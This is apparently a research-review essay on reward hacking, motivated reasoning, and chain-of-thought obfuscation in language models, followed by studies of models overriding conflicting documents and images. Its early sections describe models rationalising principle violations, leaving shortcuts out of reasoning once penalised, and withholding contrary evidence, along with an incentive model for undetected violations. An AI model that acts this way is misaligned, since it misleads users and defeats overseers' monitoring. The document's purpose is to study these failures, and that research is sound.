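When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, it also reinforces whatever reasoning came before that answer, however poor. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives an example from maths training in which option A was always correct, so the grader never rewarded a wrong answer. After training, many models chose A at high rates on questions where the correct option was placed at random, and their accuracy fell towards chance. Some larger Qwen2.5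 models kept solving the problems.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, examined the reasoning itself. They trained Llama 3 8B to favour one kind of answer, such as an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. The model wrote 16 replies with reasoning for each prompt. Training reinforced the best-scoring reply and discouraged the worst. After each of ten rounds, they gave the model a list of principles that required the opposite choice.

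The model broke the principles more often as training went on, and its reasoning increasingly argued that it was following them. In one reply, it was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate benefit, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". This trend appeared in all five settings, including one where the researchers had rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

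The model registered the principles, since it went through them one by one. It is less clear whether they weighed against the choice it was trained to make. The researchers could have tested this by measuring how much more often the model made that choice without the principles. The prompt also encouraged rationalisation, because it instructed the model to state what it thought the correct response was before considering the principles. With a stricter prompt, the model complied more, though compliance still fell during training in most settings. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

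A language model judged how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 replies independently and came within a point of the judge on 46. The reasoning easily misled a weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. It correctly flagged violations when it saw only the principles and the final answer, but approved them after reading the reasoning, and it did so more often on replies from later in training. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled on at most two of about 60 replies. This is another reason to doubt that beating GPT-5-nano shows that internal probes are better than reading the text.

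Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this is what one should expect from the incentives. Breaking a rule pays on average when

G − p × c > S

where G is the reward for succeeding by breaking the rule, S is the reward for keeping to it, p is the chance that a monitor notices and c is the penalty. With invented values of G = 10, S = 4 and c = 20, breaking the rule pays 6 on average if the monitor catches a fifth of violations, and 2 if it catches two-fifths. Training can then raise the model's reward by making violations harder to notice. Baum argues that similar incentives favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. A line of thought that treats a rule as not applying leads to the rewarded action more often than one that takes the rule seriously, so training reinforces it.

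A model can also learn to rationalise by imitation. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, fine-tuned models from three families on the replies of a model that rationalised its choices, and the fine-tuned models began to rationalise too. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either option was allowed.

### Penalising what the model writes

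Penalising bad reasoning when it appears may make it harder to detect. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this as a small training run that was not part of any released model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, so the model was not simply taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion.

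The 61% figure is a fall in the frequency of words related to shortcuts, while the other headline figure counts shortcuts. Suppose 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, but the number discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in shortcut-related words would then come from the model saying less about shortcuts it still mentioned.

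Howe and Carroll's model gave bad reasons without any pressure on its reasoning, whereas Google's model left the shortcut out of its reasoning because of a penalty. Google's figures can't show whether the model still represented a shortcut as a shortcut when it didn't mention it. Researchers could test this by training a probe on shortcuts the model discussed early in training, then applying it to the unmentioned ones at the end.

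Some models may be especially able to leave things out of their chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control what they write there. The score measures ability and doesn't show that the model in Google's training run was using it.

### What "motivated" implies about goals

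In psychology, motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. Howe and Carroll adopt this definition and distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which is text that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Either can occur without the other, since a model might record its biased reasoning accurately or write a fair argument that had no part in its decision.

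Mirtaheri and Belkin's label applies whenever a hint changes a model's answer to the hinted option, even if the model has no preferred conclusion. A model that treats an expert's opinion as evidence and updates on it would get the label, although its fault would be failing to mention the expert. Howe and Carroll's results are closer to the psychological meaning, because the trained preference persisted when the instructions opposed it. But a learned tendency to recommend immediate payoffs would explain those results without any representation of a goal or any plan to mislead.

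A few of the replies Young read refer to an aim. Qwen3.5-27B stated its aim openly, writing in its visible answer that it had to select D to satisfy the grading system described in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its thinking that it would "not explicitly state 'D is false'" in its final reasoning. That looks like a plan to withhold contrary evidence, though the model's stated reason was to avoid confusion.

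*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether models seek reward by changing what they believe about their grader and checking whether their choices follow. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents describing the preferences of the grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. A model that seeks reward should side with the grader. When the researchers instead put this information in the prompt, a simpler version of the test, models from both early and late in reinforcement learning shifted towards the grader's preference. They warn, however, that a model that recognises such a test can control what it shows.

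The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the fine-tuning test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Researchers could run a similar test on models that follow hints. If a model stopped defending the hinted option once it believed the grader ignored hints, that would suggest it had been seeking the grader's approval. If it continued, a learned habit or ordinary trust in the hint would be the better explanation.

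## Documents that contradict what the model learned

The hints in the last section were mostly bare claims, but a document can support its claim with details, reasons and references. Many AI products depend on documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Sometimes that text contradicts what the model learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final would have learned that Argentina were champions, while a later news report would name Spain. The model should follow the report, but if the report were wrong, the model should keep its learned answer. Either way, most readers would want to know that the two disagreed.

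### A false protocol for a stab wound

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models mention that a document contradicts what they learned. It used psychology, economics and health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In one question, a young man with a stab wound to the chest has very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain the sac around the heart. A language model wrote a confident article, with references, recommending that doctors drain the space around the lungs instead.

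The five models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. To make sure the documents contradicted something all five had learned, the researchers kept only questions that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Of 142 suitable questions, 86 passed. For comparison, they applied the same filter to questions from two existing collections with misleading passages, ConflictQA (general facts) and FaithEval (school science).

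In the multiple-choice experiment, each model read a false passage and a question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and then gave the letter of its answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the justification explicitly flagged a conflict with the passage's central claim. It judged each reply's chain of thought separately.

The models chose the document's answer in most replies on every question set except FaithEval, and they flagged the conflict in only about a third of replies. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged those conflicts least often.

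### Noticed in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so some of their justifications must have left out a conflict that the reasoning had mentioned. Suppose a model flags a conflict in its reasoning for 40% of replies and in its justification for 25%. Then at least 15% of its replies flag the conflict only in the reasoning. The model registered the conflict in those replies, but many chat products hide the reasoning, so the user would see only a confident answer.

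For every model, replies that flagged the conflict in the justification were much more likely to keep the learned answer. Some replies, particularly from Gemini and Qwen, flagged the conflict but adopted the document's answer anyway. Noticing a conflict may help a model resist a false document, or knowing a fact well may make a model more likely both to notice the conflict and to keep its answer. Each model answered each question five times, so comparing flagged and unflagged replies to the same question could help test these explanations.

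The most common failure was adopting the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. Luo and colleagues say the model never registered the conflict in these cases, but they examined only text.

A second experiment embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol or expanding someone's study notes. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. But the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, so they may have given low ratings and flagged conflicts because they recognized the same errors. The models also occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written from correct answers, so not every flag was a response to the planted claim.

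### What silence leaves open

When a model recommends draining the space around the lungs, its internal state may still contain the correct procedure. It may go further and represent that the document contradicts that procedure. Either could be present without appearing in the model's answer, especially as the prompt allowed only a few sentences and didn't ask about errors.

Claude flagged conflicts far more often in the justifications in its replies than in its reasoning trace, so the trace is an incomplete record too. Luo and colleagues also found that, in some cases, a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked but raised a conflict when given a task that used it.

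*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap in models instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether one reply could satisfy both, models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time. While doing the task, they acknowledged it in 22% of replies and mentioned some lesser tension in another 36%. So the models could recognise many conflicts they didn't disclose. But as with the questions put to Mythos 5 about its target, asking may trigger a comparison the model doesn't make while working.

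Luo and colleagues wrote accurate and false documents using identical prompts, so researchers could use these documents to train a probe to distinguish the model's internal states for the two kinds. However, the probe might learn to recognise false text without detecting a conflict. To rule this out, researchers could add questions that the model gets wrong without a document, so that the accurate document contradicts its learned answer. A probe that responds to those accurate documents is detecting conflict. Removing that signal from runs in which the model silently adopted a false answer would then help show whether the signal had been outweighed or left unused.

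*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that statements that agree with a model's knowledge and statements that contradict it produce separable clusters of internal states. A probe trained on one kind of data could still distinguish the two in retrieved documents. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, found less evidence of a general conflict signal. Their probes on Llama 3 models worked well within one kind of task, but when they trained the probes on factual questions and tested them on programming, accuracy was mostly near 50%, with a peak of 80.65% in a few layers of the largest model, which had eight billion parameters. The probes also learned to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt, so they may have detected the model's choice rather than the conflict.

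### A document's answer that leads and then loses

The internal evidence is more detailed for the opposite outcome, where the model answers from memory despite the document. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They identified some attention heads that promoted the answer in the prompt and others that promoted the memorised one. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. Disabling a "memory head" may therefore help on one prompt but not on another.

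In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) looked to the multilayer perceptrons, which often supply learned facts, to explain why models override documents. In their opening example, a passage says that Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme began in 1980, but the model answers 1979. They took 500 conflicts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and used the logit lens to track how the document's answer ranked at each layer. In 282 cases, it ranked first among all tokens at some layer but was not the model's final answer. It dropped from first place before the last layer in 154 of those cases and at the last layer in the other 128.

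This suggests that the model usually formed the document's answer and then replaced it with another, as GPT-J did with correct answers after false examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the correct answer never took a clear lead when a user stated a wrong opinion. Still, a word that appears often in a passage might briefly rank first whether or not it answers the question. Counting how often other words from the passage briefly ranked first would show how much of the 282 to attribute to the model recognising the document's answer as an answer.

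Ma and colleagues then tried to rescue the lost answers without telling the model what they were. They ran each prompt in full and again with only the instructions, and looked for a token v that the full prompt had made more likely:

gain(v) = log P(v | full prompt) − log P(v | instructions only)

They averaged this over the last several layers and gave extra credit to words in the passage that the model attended to. Let w be the direction that raises the chosen token's logit. Wherever a perceptron's output u pointed against w, they added a correction to the residual stream:

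correction = −α (u·w / ‖w‖²) w

With α = 1, this cancels the perceptron's opposition. A larger α turns it into support.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the document before and after the correction. NQ-Swap consists of Natural Questions passages in which researchers replaced the true answer with a false one. The last column shows results for a simpler method that contrasts the model's final scores with and without the document and changes nothing inside the model.

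| Model | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | NQ-Swap, final scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.7 → 71.2 | 60.7 → 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3 → 56.3 | 44.5 → 70.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.2 → 49.0 | 49.3 → 76.5 | 74.6 |

The correction works well as a tool. It improved all four models on the unaltered Natural Questions, while the simpler method made three of them worse. It is weaker as evidence that perceptrons suppress the document's answer, because it raises the chosen token's score by design and so could make the model more likely to output almost any token. Applying it to an unrelated word from the passage would show how much of the gain comes from raising the score alone.

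The test for opposition also uses a single token's score, although only differences between scores affect which answer the model prefers. Suppose a perceptron lowers the score of 1980, the document's answer, by 2 and the score of 1979, the memorized answer, by 5. This helps the document's answer by 3 points, but the method would classify the perceptron as opposing it. If another perceptron adds 4 to 1979 and leaves 1980 unchanged, the memorized answer gains 4 points and the method would not correct for it. Ma and colleagues call the phenomenon "parametric suppression", but their results are at least as consistent with the document's evidence being outweighed.

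### Why studies disagree about which side wins

In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, models usually followed the document over what they had learned, while Ma and colleagues started from cases in which models had kept their learned answers. Earlier results conflict too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their learned answers about 47% of the time, with a later study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the document about 96% of the time. The paper calls this a 49-point gap, but it subtracts the rate of keeping learned answers in one study from the rate of following documents in the other. If the models in the first study kept their answers 47% of the time, they followed the document at most 53% of the time, so the gap between the two rates of following is at least 43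 points.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, so the remaining details still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation is reasonable, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test both kinds of passage on the same questions. Fouilhé and colleagues provide some support for it, because all 31 of their models became more likely to give the document's answer when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement.

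How often a model follows a document also depends on how the prompt sets up the conflict. One of Jeripity Venkata's questions asks who directed the film *Supercock*. The right answer is Gus Trikonis, but the "document" is a single sentence naming David Nutter. The prompt can present that sentence before the question, or let the model answer first and then show it the sentence as a new, conflicting source. It can also tell the model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. The table shows how often five models followed the document under each arrangement. The first two columns cover 450 questions, and the last two cover 100 of them.

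| Model | Document first | Model answers first | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

A researcher who saw only the third column would conclude that models always follow the document, while one who saw only GPT-5.5's results in the fourth would conclude that they nearly always answer from memory. The last column also shows that GPT-5.5 could still resist the false sentence after reading it, but it doesn't show whether the learned answer was active in the runs where GPT-5.5 followed the document.

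The subject's fame also made a difference. When GPT-5.5 had answered first, it switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. In some of these switches, the model had little knowledge to override, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. Bae and colleagues found a similar contrast in their largest Llama 3 model, which kept its learned answer for 99% of questions about capital cities but followed the prompt on 77% of questions about Olympic winners.

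An instruction to rely on memory works less well when the passage contradicting the model is plausible. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) recorded each model's own answers, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with them. If a model answers that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time after a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% after an implausible contradiction and 33.7% after a plausible one.

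In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result because the tests differed. Jeripity Venkata's documents were single unsupported sentences about facts with one right answer, and the prompt included a warning about errors. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and asked questions on which real sources disagree.

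Sun and colleagues also tested the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned, though the conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. In the same model, therefore, a document can influence answers that should come from memory, and vice versa.

Giving a model more documents can make it less likely to repeat a memorised answer. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. The order of the documents may matter too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several conflicting documents at once. When the documents described different people or things with the same name, the first one accounted for 69% of the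 measured support for the summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. The researchers also report that Llama's internal states registered conflicts between documents, so a failure to detect them doesn't seem to explain the imbalance.

Even irrelevant text can greatly change how often a model repeats a false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, then gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same kind of paragraph made some newer models give the false answer less often. Rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Measured rates of following documents therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

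### Measuring how far memory prevails

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, proposes measures based on probabilities, which can show a document's influence even when the printed answer stays the same. The first asks how much of a model's uncertainty about the right answer a true document removes. Let S be the average of −log P over the tokens of that answer. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

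context use = (S without the document − S with it) / S without the document

and negative values count as 0. If a one-token answer goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.8, S falls from 2.30 to 0.22 and the score is 0.90. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the document lowers it to 0.8, the raw value is −1.12, so the score is 0. A model that already knows many answers can therefore score badly after very small changes in confidence. That may be part of the reason why GPT-4o-mini, which knew the most answers without a document, scored 0.78, while three Qwen2.5 models scored about 0.86 to 0.87.

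To measure how often models keep the answer they learned, Or replaced the true answer in each passage with an invented one, and counted the true answer as surviving if its average probability per token stayed above 5%. It survived in 34.9% of cases for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 33.1% for the 7-billion version, 42.5% for the 72-billion version and 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini. According to Or, the model overrode the document in these cases. But a model could give the true answer a probability of 6% and the invented one 90%, and still count as overriding the document. Fouilhé and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the two answers directly.

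### Rejecting a false document and ignoring a true one

The paper treats it as a weakness when a model keeps its learned answer despite a document that contradicts it, which is fair for a system that must report what a file contains. But the answers in these documents were invented and false, so a model asked for the facts was right to resist them. The paper acknowledges that large models may have recognised the forgeries.

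Ma and colleagues' correction raised scores much more on NQ-Swap than on the unaltered questions, so its largest gains came from getting models to repeat answers that researchers had falsified. The method would help a model accept that Spain had won the World Cup, but it could also make the model more likely to accept the false protocol for a stab wound. In Sun and colleagues' tests, real sources supported the plausible contradictions. GPT-5.2 disobeyed its instructions when it adopted them, but it wasn't necessarily wrong about the facts.

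To separate good judgement from stubbornness, researchers need to give the same model equally well-written true and false documents that contradict its learned answers. A model that follows 90% of the true documents and 80% of the false ones is mostly deferring. One that follows 60% of the true documents and 10% of the false ones keeps its learned answers more often, but is much better at distinguishing true documents from false ones. A test with only false documents couldn't separate good judgement from the general reluctance to change answers that Claude Opus 5 seemed to show in the sycophancy tests.

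Intervening on a model's internals could show why it rejects a false document. If it rejects the document because an internal signal registers the error, removing that signal should make it accept more false documents, with little change in how often it accepts true ones. If the model just tends to keep its original answers, removing the signal should have little effect on either rate.

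## Images that contradict what the model expects

Like a document, an image can contradict what a model learned, and in the experiments below the correct answer is the one the image shows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used AI image tools to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, then asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. When the picture showed a puma with five legs, the models usually answered four.

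Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which a language model receives as image tokens alongside the words of the question. If the model says that a five-legged puma in a picture has four legs, the encoder might have missed the fifth leg, the language model might not have carried that information from the image tokens to the reply, or the learned fact that pumas have four legs might have outweighed it.

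### Counting the extra leg

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On a set of unaltered pictures, they identified every subject and got every count right. On the altered animals, they counted correctly 2.12% of the time and gave the usual number 94.14% of the time. People who saw an altered picture for two seconds were right 93.75% of the time.

Across seven tasks, including flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were wrong but would have been right for the familiar version of the image. Average accuracy drops to about 11% without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gets half right.

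Recognising the subject seems to bias models towards the usual count. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38.14%. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by just 1.87 points. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a more targeted test, in which researchers blocked the image tokens that carried cues to the usual answer. This weakened the influence of learned knowledge. As a control, they blocked the same number of random tokens.

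But learned knowledge doesn't explain every error. In one experiment, the prompt gave o4-mini two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that matched the usual count fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, yet its accuracy rose only to 8.30%. It had mostly switched to other wrong numbers, so it probably couldn't count the legs. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy with the same examples and hint.

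Later models still made these errors. GPT-5 scored 30.72% across the seven tasks and 84.72% on chess pieces, but only 4.76% on animals. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a separate benchmark, GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered images and gave the usual answer in 84.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 19.5% and 73.7%. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how well the best current models count. *CounterCount* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but mostly with reasoning switched off, which may understate their ability.

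Training can reduce the problem. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts objects by listing their coordinates, scored 74.36% on the altered animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two Qwen2.5-VL models on simple drawn animals raised their accuracy from 0% to between 21.8% and 34.6%. Gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### What the encoder represented

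To find out where information about the extra leg was lost, Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. The probes had to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with four or five plain rectangles.

| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
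| Probe on the image tokens | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own reply | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The researchers conclude that the encoder detected the change and the language model overrode it. The probes suggest that the model registered the extra leg, but an image editor had added that leg, so the probes may partly have detected traces of editing. Testing them on pictures edited without changing the number of legs would show whether they did.

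The evidence for overriding is weaker. The model also did poorly on rectangles, which have no usual number, so some of its errors probably came from poor counting. The probe on the last layer read an average over many token positions, so the information may never have reached the position where the reply formed, or it may have reached it and been outweighed. The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, much as Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question. In Qwen3-0.6B, the answer margin still carried most of the signal. Comparing the logits for "five" and "four" would show whether the same was true here.

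The researchers also mapped the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they showed it an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, its last layer attended strongly to all five, but the model answered "4". The maps show the attention of the answer token. If the researchers recorded that attention at the token's own position, it appeared after the model had chosen the number, just as the signs of deception appeared after Opus 4.6 wrote "491".

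### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured attention on a larger scale. They used VisualCOT, a collection of questions about images in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. Many of the questions ask the model to read text in a document or a photograph. For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention that its H heads paid to each image patch:

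attention to patch i = (1/H) Σ_h (attention of head h to patch i)

They then computed an AUROC, which here is the chance that a random patch overlapping a box receives more attention than a random patch outside it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this averaged 0.84 across all 32 layers and 0.92 in the best four, which were near the middle of the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.80.

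Early layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers attended more to patches inside the boxes than to those outside, even when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

They tried to correct this by darkening the parts of the image that received little attention:

new pixel = (α + (1 − α) × e) × old pixel

Here e is the smoothed attention score, from 0 to 1, and α was 0.5, so a pixel with a score of 0 lost half its brightness. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose in all eight models, by 5.67 points on average and by 11.1 points in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

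The largest gain is poor evidence that LLaVA-NeXT had already found the right region. Extracting its attention took too much memory, so the researchers used attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to darken its images. The gains of 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 6.0 for Gemma 3 27B are more relevant. But the researchers also changed the prompt to instruct models to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. Highlighting a random region under the same prompt would separate the two effects.

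### Why attention doesn't prove use

Attention determines how much a head takes from a position, but not whether the information there includes what the answer needs. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a dog's legs but takes only the information "dog's leg", not the number of legs. The model could then infer "four" from what it knows about dogs. Similarly, in a document, a head might attend to the right word even though the encoder represented it too coarsely to read.

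Even if a head extracts the right content, later components may not use it. How much image tokens affect the output also depends on the layer. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes patching experiments on models that judged whether a scene was safe. Replacing an edited region's image tokens in early layers changed the verdict, but the effect faded almost to zero in deeper layers, however much attention the tokens received there.

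In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), adding a direction for spatial information to Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the target answer's logit most at layer 16, among the five layers tested, and not at all at layer 24. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's attention matched the boxes best at layers 18, 22 and 24. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but they are a reason to test whether attention at these late layers affects the answer.

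### Removing the evidence

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region that a question asked about and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

sensitivity = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum is over possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability given the original image and q is its probability given the blurred one. If there are two possible answers and blurring lowers the leading one from 90% to 78%, the score is about 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples scored below 0.05. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of samples scored below 0.05 when the blur covered just the relevant region, but only 6% did when it covered the whole image.

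A model can still answer correctly when a sample's score is low. When asked whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the lowest-scoring fifth of samples. It may have recognised the object despite the blur or inferred its presence from the surroundings.

Zhang shows six samples on which three models all gave the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence and a sensitivity below 0.01. In some, the models denied that a clearly visible object was there.

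Suppose a picture contains a spoon, but a model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. If the spoon counted against "no" but was outweighed, blurring it should make "no" more likely. If the probabilities stay the same, the spoon probably had no influence, either because the model registered it but didn't use it or because the model never registered it. Attention maps can't distinguish either case from outweighed evidence, because a model might attend to the spoon in all three.

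However, probabilities close to 100% can hide a real influence. If blurring the spoon raised "no" from 99.5% to 99.9%, the gap between the two logits would grow by about 1.6, but the sensitivity score would be only 0.004. The test would label the sample insensitive even though the spoon had counted against the error. The results favour "no influence", but reporting the logits would make the case much stronger.

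Zhang also used probes to check whether the encoders had registered the blur. On 83 samples with low sensitivity, probes distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top token changed on only 2% to 11% of samples. The gap between these figures is about 0.66 to 0.71, but a probe would be right 50% of the time by guessing, and many of the answers had no reason to change. Detecting blur also doesn't show that the encoder represented the spoon. Testing that would require a probe trained to distinguish pictures with and without spoons.

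### Failing to see and failing to recall

Some questions about a picture require a fact that the picture doesn't show. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of two ways models get such questions wrong. One model made a perceptual error, mistaking Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City, and so placed it in Beijing. Another recognised a pale tussock moth but said it came from the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia.

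The researchers tested four open models on questions about species and about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings. They first replaced each picture with a blank one and dropped any question that a model could still answer. Then they asked whether the original picture showed the correct subject, and repeated the question with three wrong names. A model passed if it said yes to the right name and no to the others. If it passed but had answered the original question wrong, they named the subject in that question and asked it again.

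| Result | Species | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly once told its name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers were correct. The researchers also tested for failures caused by poor images by taking pictures that a model had recognised and degrading them until it no longer recognised them.

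The middle row is the closest match to unused knowledge, because the model had the fact but didn't retrieve it when shown the picture. Earlier studies cited in the paper suggest that the model recognizes the subject too late in its layers to look up the fact. But confirming a name is easier than producing one, so some of these failures may be errors of perception. Asking the model to name the subject unaided would help identify these errors. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that their categories describe test results and don't establish causes.

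They also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered, and used the predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, but much of the gain came from facts supplied by GPT-5. The probes were barely better than chance at telling facts the model lacked from facts it had failed to retrieve.

### Placing one wrong answer

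The categories above don't separate unused evidence from outweighed or suppressed evidence, but patching can help. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes patching in both directions between two runs on a picture of a blue strawberry, one prompted for the visible colour and the other for the usual colour. In examples from *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), copying the states from an ordinary picture into the run on a recoloured one made three models switch to the usual colour. The researchers patched every token position because visual information is spread over hundreds of image tokens.

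For a single error, editing the picture is simpler. Suppose a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, and the logit for "five" is 4 points below the logit for "four". The following tests, with invented scores, would narrow down the cause:

1. Show the model five plain bars. If it can't count them, poor counting may be enough to explain the error.
2. Edit out the fifth leg, and make an edit of the same size elsewhere as a control. If "five" falls to 7 points behind, the leg had supported the right answer and something outweighed it. If "five" rises to 2 points behind, some component was probably using the leg against the right answer, and ablating attention heads could identify it. If the gap doesn't change, continue.
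3. Restore the leg and hide the dog's head and body, again with a control. If "five" now leads, recognising the dog had prevented the right answer from forming.
4. If "four" still leads, apply a probe trained to distinguish four legs from five on other species. If it detects the fifth leg, the model registered the evidence and left it unused. If it doesn't, the model probably never registered the leg, though a different probe might still find it.

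## Models trained to hide what they know

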